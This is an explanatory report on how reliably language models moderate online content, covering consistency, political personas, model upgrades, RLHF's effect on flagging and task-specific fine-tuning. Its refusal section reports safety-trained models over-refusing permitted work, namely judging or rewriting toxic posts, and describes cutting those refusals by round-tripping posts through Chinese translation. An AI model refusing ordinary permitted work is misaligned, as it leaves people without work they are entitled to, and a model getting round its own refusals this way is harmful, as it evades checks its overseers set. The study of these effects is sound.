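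A stronger test would use new posts, some of them harmless, and ask Hindu and Chakma people who hadn't contributed to the collection to judge the responses. Even if the results were good, the platform would have to choose whose standards to apply. Many Muslims in Bangladesh believe that idol worship is wrong, and some Hindu schools reject it too. But the Hindu expert said that general criticism of the practice seems insensitive to the Hindu minority. Mod-Guide can explain that objection to the person who wrote the post, but someone still has to decide whether it justifies removing the post.

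## Would the same post get the same verdict twice?

A moderator's accuracy doesn't measure its consistency. Suppose a model is right on 90% of posts and its developer replaces it with a version that is also right on 90%. If the two versions make their mistakes on different posts, their verdicts differ on 20% of posts. It seems to the people who wrote those posts that someone has changed the rules, even though nobody has.

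People aren't very consistent either, as Willner's test at Facebook showed. Some programs do better. A word list, for example, gives the same text the same verdict until someone edits the list. But a prompted model's verdict on the same text can change for several reasons.

### Running the same prompt again

A setting called temperature controls how a language model chooses among possible next tokens. At temperature 1, it picks at random according to their probabilities. At a lower temperature T, it raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1, which favours the most likely token. At 0, it always picks the most likely token.

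Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.75 to "yes, this is a violation" and 0.25 to "no." At temperature 1, two runs give the same verdict about 63% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²). At temperature 0.5, the probability of "yes" rises to 0.9, and the runs match 82% of the time. At temperature 0, they should always match, although rounding differences in a provider's computers can occasionally change the verdict in a close case.

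Repeated runs vary less than this example might suggest, because most posts aren't such close calls for the model. Lu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Capabilities of Large Language Models in Detecting Offensive Language*, ran models at five temperatures from 0 to 1. Even on tweets that had split human annotators three to two, the agreement score between runs stayed above 0.75. A platform can remove most of the remaining variation by setting the temperature to 0, but a model that misjudges a post will then keep misjudging it.

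### Rewording the prompt

The Spotify researchers found that small edits to a policy changed some verdicts but not overall accuracy. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* tested larger changes. Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 judged 1,000 random Bluesky posts under four versions of the policy, ranging from short definitions to the full text. Gemma's verdict stayed the same on 95% of posts and Qwen's on 96%.

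Those figures are less impressive than they look, because a model that never flagged anything would score 100%. People had found only 27 violations of any kind, including nudity and gore, among the 1,000 posts, yet Gemma's verdict changed on about 50. Some of the changes were improvements, since the detailed rules reduced false alarms. But for about 1% of posts, the verdict switched from acceptable to violating when the researchers added the reasons behind the policy, then switched back when they added the detailed rules.

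*To Facilitate or Not to Facilitate* (2026) found broadly consistent judgements on the related task of deciding when to step into an online discussion. The researchers gave six models five versions of the instructions, two of which warned against intervening too much. Some models, such as the small Qwen-7B, were more sensitive to the wording than others.

The verdict can also depend on the post's wording. People who deliberately rewrite hateful text can still get some of it past automated moderators, although *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs* (Becker, Jongen and colleagues, 2026) found OpenAI's newer moderation model slightly more robust than its predecessor.

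### Giving the model a political identity

Prompts often tell a model what role to play. In *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation*, Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2025) tested how much a political role changes a model's verdicts. They had a model take the Political Compass Test as each of 200,000 invented personas. The test is a 62-item questionnaire that places people on a left–right economic scale and an authoritarian–libertarian social scale. They then chose 100 personas from each corner of the resulting chart and had the model play each one while judging the same 10,000 statements.

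The personas had almost no effect on average accuracy. Qwen2.5-32B was right on 80.8% of statements without a persona and 81.3% with one. But Llama 3.1 70B flagged 31.5% of the statements when playing people on the authoritarian right and 36.7% when playing people on the libertarian left. Judging by the reported precision, only about 200 of the 520 extra flags were correct. The extra false alarms roughly cancelled out the extra hate speech caught, so accuracy differed by only one percentage point between the two groups.

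Personas with similar politics also agreed with each other more than with their opponents, especially in larger models. When judging hateful Reddit posts about political groups such as communists and conservatives, personas tended to defend their own side.

These were the most extreme personas out of 200,000, so a normal prompt would probably have a smaller effect. The experiment also doesn't show which way a model leans without a persona. In *Confident, Calibrated, or Complicit*, Selvaganapathy and Nasim gave political personas to models with more and less safety training. The models with more safety training were right more often (69.0% against 64.1%), and the personas changed their verdicts less. *Hateful Person or Hateful Model?* (2025) reports that describing a personality type in the prompt, with no political content, also changed hate speech verdicts, by an amount that depended on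 the model and the dataset. A platform has little reason to put a personality in a moderation prompt, but if it does, it should keep the description fixed.

### Replacing the model with a newer version

Kumar and colleagues ran their Reddit experiment on two releases of GPT-3.5 with the same prompts and comments. The table shows medians across the 95 communities.

| | March 2023 release | June 2023 release |
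|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 68% | 63% |
| Precision | 75% | 83% |
| Recall | 63% | 40% |
| F1 | 0.68 | 0.53 |

For 1,000 comments from one community, half of them removed by moderators, the median figures imply that the March release would flag about 420 and the June release about 240. At least 180 verdicts (18%) would therefore change, although accuracy fell by only five points. This estimate is rough because it is based on medians. Kumar and colleagues couldn't tell why the model had changed.

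More recent models differ in the same way. In the 2026 test on Reddit posts about AI, GPT-5.4-mini missed more toxic posts than the earlier GPT-5-mini but raised far fewer false alarms. A forum that upgraded would have seen its flags fall by nearly half under the same rules. Moderators would need to know about that drop, whether or not they welcomed it.

Older classifiers can also change without warning, as Perspective did when Jigsaw retrained it. A platform that runs an open model on its own computers can keep the same version indefinitely. A platform that pays for access can often request a dated release, but only until the provider retires it. Before switching, the platform should run both versions on a fixed set of its own posts and compare the verdicts post by post, since averages can hide most of the changes.

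### Choosing another company's model

*Model-Dependent Moderation* (Fasching and Lelkes, 2025) compared seven systems on the same sentences. Four were general-purpose models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3. The others were Perspective and the dedicated moderation services of OpenAI and Mistral. Newer models have since replaced the general-purpose ones.

The researchers built each sentence from "all" or "some", one of 125 groups, a hateful phrase and, in most cases, a call for hostility or harm. The groups included races, religions, political camps and people with particular interests, and some of the names were slurs. Every combination appeared once, which gave 958,500 sentences, or 7,668 about each group. The researchers gave the general-purpose models no definition of hate speech, in order to test each model's own interpretation of the term.

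All of these sentences were meant to be hateful, yet their average score ranged from 0.51 for Perspective to 0.94 for Mistral's moderation service. This difference alone doesn't mean much, because the systems don't share a scale and a platform can set a lower threshold for a system that gives lower scores. Differences in how the systems rank groups are more serious. The table shows average scores for the same sentences about two groups.

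| System | "Woke people" | Christians |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral moderation service | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.54 | 0.64 |
| Perspective | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| OpenAI moderation service | 0.42 | 0.81 |

OpenAI's moderation service gave the lowest score in the first column and the second-highest score in the second column. No threshold would make its verdicts match GPT-4o's on both groups, even though OpenAI makes both systems.

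Part of the disagreement is about policy. Many platforms protect religion but not political opinion, so a system that scores attacks on Christians higher may be applying an ordinary hate speech rule. Some of the disagreement over the researchers' positive sentences is also about policy. Mistral's service scored praise for members of the Ku Klux Klan above 0.99, while OpenAI's scored it 0.03. One forum might want to remove such praise as support for a hate group, and another might leave it up because it attacks nobody. When a positive sentence contained a racial slur for Black people, Claude scored it between 0.86 and 1.00 and OpenAI's service between 0.02 and 0.14. People judging such a sentence would also want to know who was speaking.

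The study can't show which system is right. The researchers' school, the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg School for Communication, said in 2025 that they were comparing the results with people's perceptions of hate speech. The study also used template sentences, which are unlike most real posts. Still, *xList-Hate* (2026) similarly concludes from earlier research that prompted models don't share a single, stable notion of hate speech.

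In the Bluesky experiment, giving every model the same detailed rules increased agreement between most pairs of models, while adding only the reasons for the policy made little difference. On posts that Bluesky had already moderated, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 had an agreement score of 0.78 under the full policy. When they disagreed, they tended to cite different parts of it. Gemma often labeled a post rude and quoted the definition of rudeness, while Qwen labeled the same post safe and quoted the exceptions. A policy writer could use such posts to decide where an exception should end.

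Models still disagree when they are given the same rules. Judging from their precision and recall under the full policy, Gemini 3.5 flagged about 33 of the 1,000 random posts and GPT-5.6 flagged about 50. So Gemini passed at least a third of the posts that GPT-5.6 flagged.

### Changing the group or the speaker

A single model can also apply different standards to different groups. Fasching and Lelkes asked the general-purpose models for both a score and a yes-or-no label, then estimated the score at which each model's label switched to "yes". OpenAI's and Mistral's moderation services used one cut-off for every group, about 0.40 and 0.63 respectively, but the general-purpose models' cut-offs varied by group. Mistral Large's was about 0.4 for sentences about Christians and 0.5 for sentences about Asians, so it would probably label a sentence scoring 0.45 "yes" if it was about Christians and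 "no" if it was about Asians. Even a fixed cut-off doesn't guarantee equal treatment, because the group can affect the score.

The effect of the group is harder to isolate in tests on ordinary text. Becker and colleagues had GPT-5-mini label an existing collection of nearly 8,000 machine-written texts and compared its labels with people's. Its F1 was 0.96 on texts about Christians and Mormons, but only 0.75 on texts about Asians and 0.76 on texts about Black people. The texts about each group were different, so some groups' texts may have been harder to judge. F1 also depends on the share of texts that are hateful. Wang and Song's templates avoid both problems because only the group changes from one sentence to the next.

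The author's apparent identity can also change a verdict. *Who Speaks Matters* (Malik, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens when a text contains signs of the speaker's ethnicity. The 2024 version of the paper tested four models with explicit and implicit signs, and attributed part of the problem to the models' poor handling of dialects. Verdicts flipped more often for some ethnicities than for others, and less often with larger models. Identity can be relevant when someone uses a reclaimed slur, but an ordinary complaint should not be classified as hate speech because of its author's dialect.

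### When people disagree too

When people disagree about a post, a model can't match all of them. Lu and colleagues studied this using 10,753 tweets, each labelled offensive or not by five trained annotators. They gave 12 models the tweets without examples and compared the models' verdicts with the annotators' majority verdict. The last column shows how often one of the five annotators, chosen at random, would match the majority.

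| Annotators' votes | Share of tweets | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 | Llama 3 8B | One annotator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 42% | 94% | 93% | 86% | 100% |
| 4–1 | 29% | 81% | 76% | 68% | 80% |
| 3–2 | 28% | 60% | 60% | 55% | 60% |

GPT-4o did about as well as one of the annotators on the tweets that divided them, although Lu and colleagues take the sharp drop in accuracy on those tweets as a sign that models can't resolve subjective cases. GPT-4o fell short more clearly on the unanimous tweets, where it was wrong 6% of the time. Larger models also had an advantage mainly on clear cases. Llama 3 70B's F1 was about 11 points higher than the 8B version's on unanimous tweets, but only three points higher on 3–2 tweets.

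However, the models tended to treat contested tweets as offensive. When three annotators called a tweet acceptable and two called it offensive, the models agreed with the majority only 46% of the time on average.

*Can LLMs Evaluate What They Cannot Annotate?* (Piot, Otero and colleagues, 2025) compared agreement among three people with agreement among three models (Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral Nemo and a small version of DeepSeek-R1) on two English datasets and one Spanish one. Depending on the dataset, the average agreement score was 0.50 to 0.78 between pairs of people and 0.17 to 0.24 between pairs of models. Nemo's agreement with the human majority was about 0.3, and the other two models' was close to chance.

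The models also made opposite kinds of mistakes. On one English dataset, Llama missed 2,794 hateful posts and raised 691 false alarms, while Nemo missed 620 and raised 7,175. The test was hard because the models were small, compressed to save memory, and had to answer in one word without a definition of hate speech. The researchers also treated "no" as the correct answer for posts that were offensive but not hateful, which probably explains many of Nemo's false alarms.

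Piot and colleagues also tried a measure designed for subjective tasks. It divides the agreement between people and models by the geometric mean of the agreement within each group, so it doesn't penalise models for disagreements among people. This raised the score to between 0.36 and 0.41. But the measure also adjusts for disagreements among the models, even though a post judged by only one model could get a different verdict from another.

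Models that are unreliable on single posts may still be useful for comparing classifiers. The researchers simulated classifiers of varying quality by flipping different shares of the human labels. They then ranked these classifiers using the human labels and again using each model's labels. Nemo's rankings nearly matched the human ones on all three datasets, with rank correlations of at least 0.95, where 1 means an identical order. On one dataset, DeepSeek's ranking was close to the reverse of the human one, with a correlation of -0.75. Real classifiers would be a harder test because their mistakes aren't random. A classifier that misses sarcasm could get an undeservedly high rank from a model that misses it too.

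### Sending doubtful posts to people

Platforms can tolerate contested posts if the model identifies them. A platform might act automatically when the model is at least 90% confident and send everything else to a moderator. If the model is well calibrated, at most about 10% of the automatic decisions will be wrong. An overconfident model may report 95% confidence on posts where it is right only 60% of the time, and no moderator will check them because they are above the threshold.

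Based on its results on the five-annotator tweets, GPT-4o would make about 196 mistakes per 1,000 tweets, 114 of them on the roughly 285 tweets that split the annotators three to two. If it were least confident on exactly those tweets, moderators could find 114 mistakes, or 58% of the total, by reviewing 28% of the posts. If its confidence were unrelated to its mistakes, reviewing the same number of posts would uncover only about 56.

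Lu and colleagues ran each model at the five temperatures and measured its confidence as the share of runs that labelled a tweet offensive. They defined the error as the average squared difference between this share and the share of annotators who labelled the tweet offensive. When annotators split 3–2, their share is 0.4 or 0.6. On these tweets, a model whose runs were split evenly would have an error of about 0.01, while one that gave the same answer in every run and matched the majority 60% of the time would have an error of 0.24. GPT-4o's error was 0.19, much closer to that of the model that always repeated its answer. Putting a few labelled examples in the prompt improved its accuracy but slightly increased this error on the 3–2 tweets.

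Asking a model how sure it is may not help. In an earlier (2025) version of their paper, Selvaganapathy and Nasim found that models were so overconfident that their stated certainty was unreliable. Reasoning before the verdict may make the overconfidence worse.

A platform can correct some overconfidence by labeling a sample of its own posts, checking how often the model is right at each level of confidence, and raising the threshold accordingly. This works only if doubtful posts get lower confidence scores than clear ones. If both get 95%, no threshold will separate them. The platform also has to repeat the check whenever it changes the model or the prompt.

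Disagreement between models may be a better warning than one model's confidence. Lu and colleagues found that different models often disagreed on the tweets that had divided people, even though each model's verdicts were stable. A platform could run two models from different companies and send a moderator the posts on which they differ. This method would still miss the posts that both models get wrong in the same way.

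## What do instruction tuning and RLHF do to a model's verdicts?

Almost every model that a platform can prompt has gone through instruction tuning, and most have also had RLHF or something like it. Both could help with moderation, though neither is designed for it. Instruction tuning should make a model better at applying the policy in its prompt and at answering with one of the permitted labels. RLHF rewards harmless replies, so it might also make a model better at recognizing harmful text.

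*Harnessing Artificial Intelligence to Combat Online Hate* (2024) compared three models on HateCheck. GPT-3.5 did best, which the paper says was expected because OpenAI had refined it through many rounds of RLHF. Llama 2 came close, while Falcon did worse than random guessing, and the paper attributes this difference to how each model was tuned for chat. It adds that the results may also be due to GPT-3.5 being the largest of the three and to Llama 2's developers deliberately leaving toxic text in its pretraining data.

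### The same models before and after instruction tuning

Reif and Schwartz (2024), in *Beyond Performance*, made a more careful comparison, though not on moderation. They tested the base (pretrained-only) and instruction-tuned versions of five models from the Llama 2, Mistral and Falcon families on 279 general classification and multiple-choice tasks.

Tuning raised accuracy and made it more even across labels. Reif and Schwartz measured unevenness as the standard deviation of a model's accuracy on each label, divided by its overall accuracy. With two examples or none in the prompt, base models scored around 0.9 and tuned models 0.6 or more. On a task with equal numbers of "yes" and "no" items, a score of 0.9 could mean that a model is right on 95% of the "no" items and 5% of the "yes" items, while a score of 0.6 could mean 96% and 24%. So a tuned model is a much better starting point for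 a moderator, but it may still be good at recognising only one of the labels.

Tuning often made the models' probabilities worse by moving their averages further from an even split between labels. Reif and Schwartz measured this by averaging the probability each model gave to each label, weighting the labels equally. If "yes" averages 0.7 and "no" 0.3, the distance from an even split is 0.2. If a platform uses the probability as a score, a larger distance means that a cut-off of 0.5 may favour one label. The accuracy gains for Llama 2 may be inflated, since its tuning data overlapped with the benchmark, but Mistral and Falcon showed similar trends.

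### Four models, seven test sets

In *LLM Sensitivity Challenges in Abusive Language Detection*, Zhang, Hangya and Fraser (2025) asked whether instruction tuning and RLHF push moderation verdicts in different directions. They tested four models that are now old. Flan-T5 XL and OPT-IML 1.3B had instruction tuning but no RLHF, while GPT-3.5 (January 2024 release) and LLaMA 2-Chat 7B had both.

The seven English test sets came from six collections. Four used yes-or-no labels and three used a set of three labels. All prompts were zero-shot, but the researchers used labelled development data to pick the wording and settings that worked best for each model, which a platform with no labels couldn't do.

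For a given label, they defined a model's prediction bias as

bias = (FP − FN) / (TP + FN)

For the abusive label, TP is the number of abusive posts the model flags, FN the number it misses, and FP the number of acceptable posts it flags. Suppose people call 100 of 1,000 posts abusive, and a model flags 60 of those and 20 acceptable ones. Its bias is (20 − 40) / 100, or −20%, because it flags 80 posts where people flagged 100. If it flagged the same 60 and 90 acceptable ones, its bias would be +50%. A bias of zero means only that the totals match, so a model that misses 40 abusive posts and wrongly flags 40 acceptable ones scores zero.

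When abuse is rare, the bias measure can go much further above zero than below it. Its minimum is −100%, but a model that flags everything scores +134% on a dataset that is 43% abusive and +1,150% on one that is 8% abusive. This affects the results on the yes-or-no datasets, where the table gives each model's bias for the abusive label.

| Dataset | Abusive share | Flan-T5 | OPT-IML | GPT-3.5 | LLaMA 2-Chat |
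|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil-Comments | 8% | −32% | +112% | +86% | +508% |
| HASOC | 25% | −24% | −60% | +7% | +2% |
| OLID | 28% | −38% | −47% | +5% | +29% |
| HatEval | 43% | 0% | −52% | −16% | +15% |
| Average | | −24% | −12% | +21% | +139% |
| Average without Civil-Comments | | −21% | −53% | −1% | +16% |

On average across the four datasets, instruction-tuned models under-predicted abuse and models with RLHF over-predicted it. Zhang and colleagues report that each model erred in the same direction across datasets, with only two exceptions. The clear exceptions in the table are OPT-IML on Civil-Comments and GPT-3.5 on HatEval, while Flan-T5's bias on HatEval was almost zero.

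LLaMA 2-Chat's average comes mostly from Civil-Comments, which the paper describes as a set of Wikipedia comments. The model flagged about 49% of them. Its F1 score implies that it caught 86% of the toxic comments, but only about one in seven of its flags was correct. That would make it useless as an automatic moderator for such a site. On the other three datasets, its over-prediction was mild. GPT-3.5 had no consistent tendency in either direction.

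The evidence that RLHF models flag more than instruction-tuned ones is stronger than the evidence that the two groups err in opposite directions. LLaMA 2-Chat flagged more than either instruction-tuned model on every dataset, and GPT-3.5 flagged more than Flan-T5 on three of the four. Flagging more didn't make the RLHF models better or worse overall. On the datasets other than Civil-Comments, Flan-T5, GPT-3.5 and LLaMA 2-Chat all had an average F1 of about 0.63 on the abusive label, while OPT-IML, the smallest model, averaged 0.39.

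The results are more mixed on datasets with three labels. On HateXplain, GPT-3.5 and LLaMA 2-Chat called posts "normal" about 70% less often than the annotators did, which fits the idea that they are oversensitive. But GPT-3.5 used "offensive" 2.6 times as often as the annotators and "hate speech" less than half as often. In HASOC's second task, where every post is abusive and the model only has to say which kind of abuse it is, GPT-3.5 used "hate speech" 58% less often than the annotators, and LLaMA 2-Chat 88% less often. A platform that removes only hate speech can therefore get too few flags from a model that over-predicts abuse in general. But on the tweets that Davidson and colleagues collected, where only about 6% are hate speech, all four models overused the "hate speech" label.

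### Telling the model how common abuse is

Zhang and colleagues tried to correct the bias by stating in the prompt how common each label was. One version gave percentages from the training data, and the other only ranked the labels, for example by saying that offensive posts are more common than normal ones. The table shows LLaMA 2-Chat's bias for the abusive label.

| Dataset | Original prompt | With percentages | With ranking |
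|---|---|---|---|
| Civil-Comments | +508% | +285% | +94% |
| HASOC | +2% | +2% | −67% |
| OLID | +29% | +21% | −55% |
| HatEval | +15% | +22% | −9% |
| Average | +139% | +82% | −9% |

The ranking's average bias of −9% is small only because a large surplus of flags on one dataset offsets large shortfalls on two others. The ranking also lowered average F1 on the abusive label from 0.53 to 0.43. Percentages were safer and raised F1 slightly, to 0.55, but they left most of the over-prediction on Civil-Comments in place.

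Neither version helped GPT-3.5 on average. Telling it which labels it had used too much or too little did help, moving its average bias from +21% to −5%. On Civil-Comments, this feedback cut the number of flags almost in half. But the F1 scores imply that about 30% of flags were right both before and after, while recall fell from 56% to 30%. The feedback therefore made GPT-3.5 flag fewer comments without making it any better at telling toxic comments from acceptable ones.

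Wrongly stating in the prompt that half of all posts were abusive raised GPT-3.5's average bias to +117%. To supply the true rate, a platform would first have to label a random sample of posts, and repeat this as the rate changed. Flan-T5 and OPT-IML, which mostly under-predicted abuse, didn't benefit from being given the frequency of abuse.

### Is the tuning the cause?

Zhang and colleagues explain the two tendencies separately. Instruction-tuning collections include abuse datasets in which most posts are harmless, so a model trained on them may learn to favour the non-abusive label. They conjecture that safety training through RLHF leads a model to label anything suspicious as abusive. They point out that Llama 2 refused more harmless requests when its developers added more safety data to its training. That is suggestive, but refusing a user's request is a different task from judging someone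 else's post.

The experiment can't confirm either explanation because the models differed in family, training data and size, which ranged from 1.3 billion to 7 billion parameters (GPT-3.5's size is unpublished). GPT-3.5 and LLaMA 2-Chat had instruction tuning as well as RLHF, so the experiment doesn't compare one method with the other. Each model also had its own prompt; LLaMA 2-Chat, for instance, had to answer with a number and GPT-3.5 with a word.

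A direct test would take one base model, save a copy after each stage of training, and give every copy the same prompt and posts. This is feasible, since Edman and colleagues compared a model before and after training on moderation data. The evidence on general-purpose tuning is less direct.

Kotte (2026), in *Two Wrongs, No Right*, tested Zephyr, its close relative Mistral-Instruct, and Qwen2.5-Instruct, which each have about 7 billion parameters. According to *Zephyr* (2023), the model's developers started with Mistral 7B, trained it on example conversations, and then applied direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts a model to favour the better of two answers without a separate reward model. Another AI model ranked the answers instead of people, so this isn't strictly RLHF.

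| Task | Model | Abusive tweets missed | Acceptable tweets flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | Zephyr | 32% | 24% |
| Hate speech | Mistral-Instruct | 5% | 60% |
| Hate speech | Qwen2.5-Instruct | 7% | 53% |
| Offensive language | Zephyr | 73% | 3% |
| Offensive language | Mistral-Instruct | 31% | 17% |
| Offensive language | Qwen2.5-Instruct | 26% | 18% |

Zephyr, which Kotte describes as heavily trained on preferences, missed nearly three-quarters of the offensive tweets. This suggests that preference training does not always make a model more inclined to flag. Zephyr's hate speech results also show that prediction bias can mislead. Of 500 tweets, 215 were hateful and Zephyr labelled 215 as hateful, so its bias was zero even though it missed about 68 hateful tweets and wrongly flagged about 68 others.

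Kotte warns that this isn't a causal test, because the models differ in data and training recipe as well as family. But it does make the method alone an unlikely explanation. Preference training rewards whatever the raters prefer, so raters who value caution may produce a model that flags freely, while raters who mainly compare how helpful the answers are may have little effect on the model's strictness, or reduce it. When Kotte added language about safety, fairness and avoiding harm to the prompt, all three models flagged slightly fewer tweets as hate speech.

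The Zephyr paper also compares versions of Mistral 7B that skipped one training stage or the other. A test of how each stage affects moderation would need these versions, but the paper evaluates them as chatbots.

### Following bias through training

Two projects did follow models through training, but both measured prejudice in the models themselves instead of their verdicts on posts. Earlier researchers had compared ready-made models and found the strongest covert biases, meaning prejudice that a model shows without openly stating it, in those with RLHF. *Aligning to What?* (2025) trained its own models and found that these biases were already present after pretraining and that RLHF barely changed them, whichever technique, dataset or base model was used. Controlled training could likewise fail to reproduce differences in over-prediction found by comparing ready-made models.

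*Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) tested OLMo 2 1B, a small model whose developers publish copies from each training stage, on CrowS-Pairs. This test measures how often a model favours the more stereotyped of two similar sentences, with 0.5 as the neutral score. OLMo scored 0.591 after instruction tuning, 0.599 after DPO, and 0.594 after 1,200 steps of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). RLVR, the last stage, rewards answers that a program can check, such as solutions to mathematics problems. These stages hardly affected stereotypes, but a model's threshold for calling a post toxic could still change even if its stereotypes don't.

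Safety training may help accuracy a little. In Selvaganapathy and Nasim's test on hate speech, models with more safety training were about five percentage points more accurate than "uncensored" ones. In the preprint, Selvaganapathy and Nasim (2025), the difference was almost 15 points. The test compared finished models, so something other than safety training may account for the five-point gap.

Many recent models are trained to reason, either in addition to RLHF or instead of it. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) compares RLHF and reasoning models that share a base, such as Llama 3.3 70B with RLHF and a reasoning version of Llama 70B. It uses five datasets, including one of Gab posts that several people had checked for hate speech. The reasoning models predicted the majority's label better than their RLHF counterparts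 in only 36% of comparisons. On items where the annotators were closely divided, they came closer to the actual split in only 18% of comparisons.

Ni and colleagues suggest that rewarding a single correct answer is unsuited to tasks on which people reasonably differ. Asking the RLHF models to reason first usually improved their predictions, so reasoning itself wasn't the problem. However, the results pool hate speech with emotions and chatbot preferences. The smaller reasoning models also aren't a pure test of reinforcement learning, because they had learned by imitating the output of DeepSeek-R1.

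The same experiment offers a way to find contested posts. It compared asking a model what share of annotators would say yes with running the model ten times and counting its answers. Asking directly gave a better estimate on divided items in 98% of comparisons, but it usually made the majority label less accurate. A platform might therefore use one prompt to get the verdict and another to decide whether a person should check it.

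### Newer models err in both directions

Zhang and colleagues' formula for prediction bias is equivalent to recall divided by precision, minus one, so it can be applied to published results for newer models. The first five rows use the tests on YouTube comments and Reddit posts about AI. The last row uses Becker and colleagues' test of GPT-5-mini on machine-written text, in which the model wrongly flagged 748 texts and missed 270.

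| Model | Test | Recall | Precision | Prediction bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | YouTube comments | 72% | 92% | −22% |
| GPT-4.1 | YouTube comments | 84% | 89% | −6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | YouTube comments | 87% | 77% | +14% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Reddit posts about AI | 79% | 73% | +8% |
| GPT-5-mini | Reddit posts about AI | 98% | 50% | +96% |
| GPT-5-mini | Machine-written text | 92% | 82% | +12% |

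These are all commercial models whose developers use some form of preference training, yet their biases don't all run in the same direction. Even a single model's bias can vary widely between tests, as GPT-5-mini's did, from +12% to +96%. GPT-3.5's results also varied. Its June 2023 release flagged about half as many Reddit comments as moderators had removed, while the later release over-predicted abuse on average in Zhang and colleagues' experiment.

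Models can miss much of the hate speech in languages other than English. In *MultiSoc-4D* (2026), models labelling Bengali social media posts missed, on average, 37 of the 46 that people had labelled hateful. They tended to fall back on labels such as "no", "neutral" and "other". The exact rate is uncertain with only 46 hateful posts, but a general tendency towards caution would have made the models flag too many posts rather than too few.

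RLHF alone is therefore a poor guide to whether a model will flag too much or too little on a given forum. A platform can learn more by testing the model on a few hundred labelled posts from that forum, if it counts misses and false alarms separately.

### When the model refuses to answer

Safety training teaches a model to decline harmful requests, so it may also refuse to judge an abusive post because the request contains abusive text. *A bias towards neutrality?* (Rogers and Zhang, 2025) treats the effect of such safeguards on labelling as a major challenge for social scientists who use these models.

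*Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (Im, Yuan and Färber, 2026) measured refusals on a related task, rewriting toxic posts to remove the toxicity. The nine models tested, including GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 27B, refused between about 3% and 32% of the time, depending on the model and dataset. Those figures include responses that rewrote the post but added moral advice, and a model may refuse less often when it only has to answer yes or no.

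The posts that models refused to rewrite were generally more toxic than average, although swearing affected refusals less than meaning did. Posts about nationality made up 1.63 times as large a share of the refusals as of the datasets. The ratio was 1.49 for religion and 1.36 for political ideology, but only 0.81 for gender and sex. Translating English posts into Chinese, having a model rewrite them and translating them back cut the refusal rate from 11.8% to 1.1%. If this method were used for moderation, translation errors could change the verdicts.

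Researchers often drop responses that don't contain a valid label. Suppose a test has 100 abusive posts and 900 acceptable ones, and a model refuses to judge 25 of the abusive posts and 5 of the acceptable ones. Among the rest, it correctly flags 60 posts and wrongly flags 20. Its scores depend on how the researchers treat the 30 refusals.

| Treatment of refusals | Recall | Precision | Prediction bias |
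|---|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 80% | 75% | +7% |
| Count them as "acceptable" | 60% | 75% | −20% |
| Count them as "abusive" | 85% | 77% | +10% |

Leaving out the posts a model refuses to judge makes a model that leaves 40 abusive posts unflagged look as if it had missed only 15. It also makes under-prediction look like over-prediction. On a real platform, a refused post stays up, comes down or goes to a person, and a test should count it accordingly.

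Zhang and colleagues dropped every response that didn't begin with a valid label, but this probably had little effect on their yes-or-no results. If one model had refused many more abusive posts than acceptable ones, the mix of posts left to score would have changed. But judging by the bias figures for the two labels, the mix was nearly the same for all four models on each dataset.

Refusals can also hide unequal treatment of groups. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026) examined tools that rate how biased a model's responses are. Two language models used as judges rated nearly all refusals as unbiased, so including refusals made the group that the model refused more often look better treated. Each judge rates one response at a time, so it can't detect that refusals are more common for one group. HurtLex, a list of offensive words, instead led to every refusal being counted as offensive, because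 the software split "can't" into "can" and "t", and "can" was on the list. To catch either problem, a platform would have to count refusals separately for each group before calculating any other score.

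## Can training for the task make them more reliable?

A developer can train a general-purpose model further on moderation decisions. In published tests, this usually makes the model much better at reproducing the kind of labels it was trained on. The improvement is smaller on posts that come from other sources or were labelled under different rules.

### Three training objectives

In supervised tuning, the developer shows the model a prompt q, containing a post and usually a policy, along with the label y that people chose. Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce

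loss = −log P(y | q)

If people labeled a post a violation and the model gives that label a probability of 0.25, the loss is 1.39. If the probability rises to 0.75, the loss falls to 0.29. Instruction tuning uses the same objective, but here all the examples concern moderation.

Preference optimisation uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, a better one (y⁺) and a worse one (y⁻). In direct preference optimisation (DPO), the developer keeps an unchanged copy of the starting model for comparison and minimises

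loss = −log σ(β [log(P(y⁺ | q) / P₀(y⁺ | q)) − log(P(y⁻ | q) / P₀(y⁻ | q))])

P₀ is the probability under the unchanged copy, σ is a function that converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how close the model stays to its starting point. The loss falls as the better answer gains probability and the worse one loses it. For a bare yes-or-no verdict, a pair contains no more information than a label, because if "violation" is right then "no violation" is wrong. Pairs can add information if the answers include reasons, since people may prefer one explanation of a correct verdict to another.

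In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to each prompt and a program scores them, for example with 1 if the verdict matches an expert's label and 0 if it doesn't. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, a paper by Meta researchers, uses a method that compares each answer's reward R with the rewards of the others in its group:

A = (R − mean reward) / standard deviation of rewards

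Training makes answers with a positive advantage (A) more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If six of eight answers to a post match the expert's label, those six get an A of about 0.58 and the other two get about −1.73. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, A is zero and the model learns nothing from that post. Experts only have to supply the label, because the model writes its own reasoning.

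### One model for 36 datasets

Edman and colleagues built HIPPO by supervised tuning of Qwen3-4B, a small open model with 4 billion parameters. They trained it on about 650,000 examples from 36 English datasets, covering 61 tasks. In most tasks, the model answers yes or no or chooses between categories. In a few, it picks out the toxic words in a post, rewrites the post politely or replies to it.

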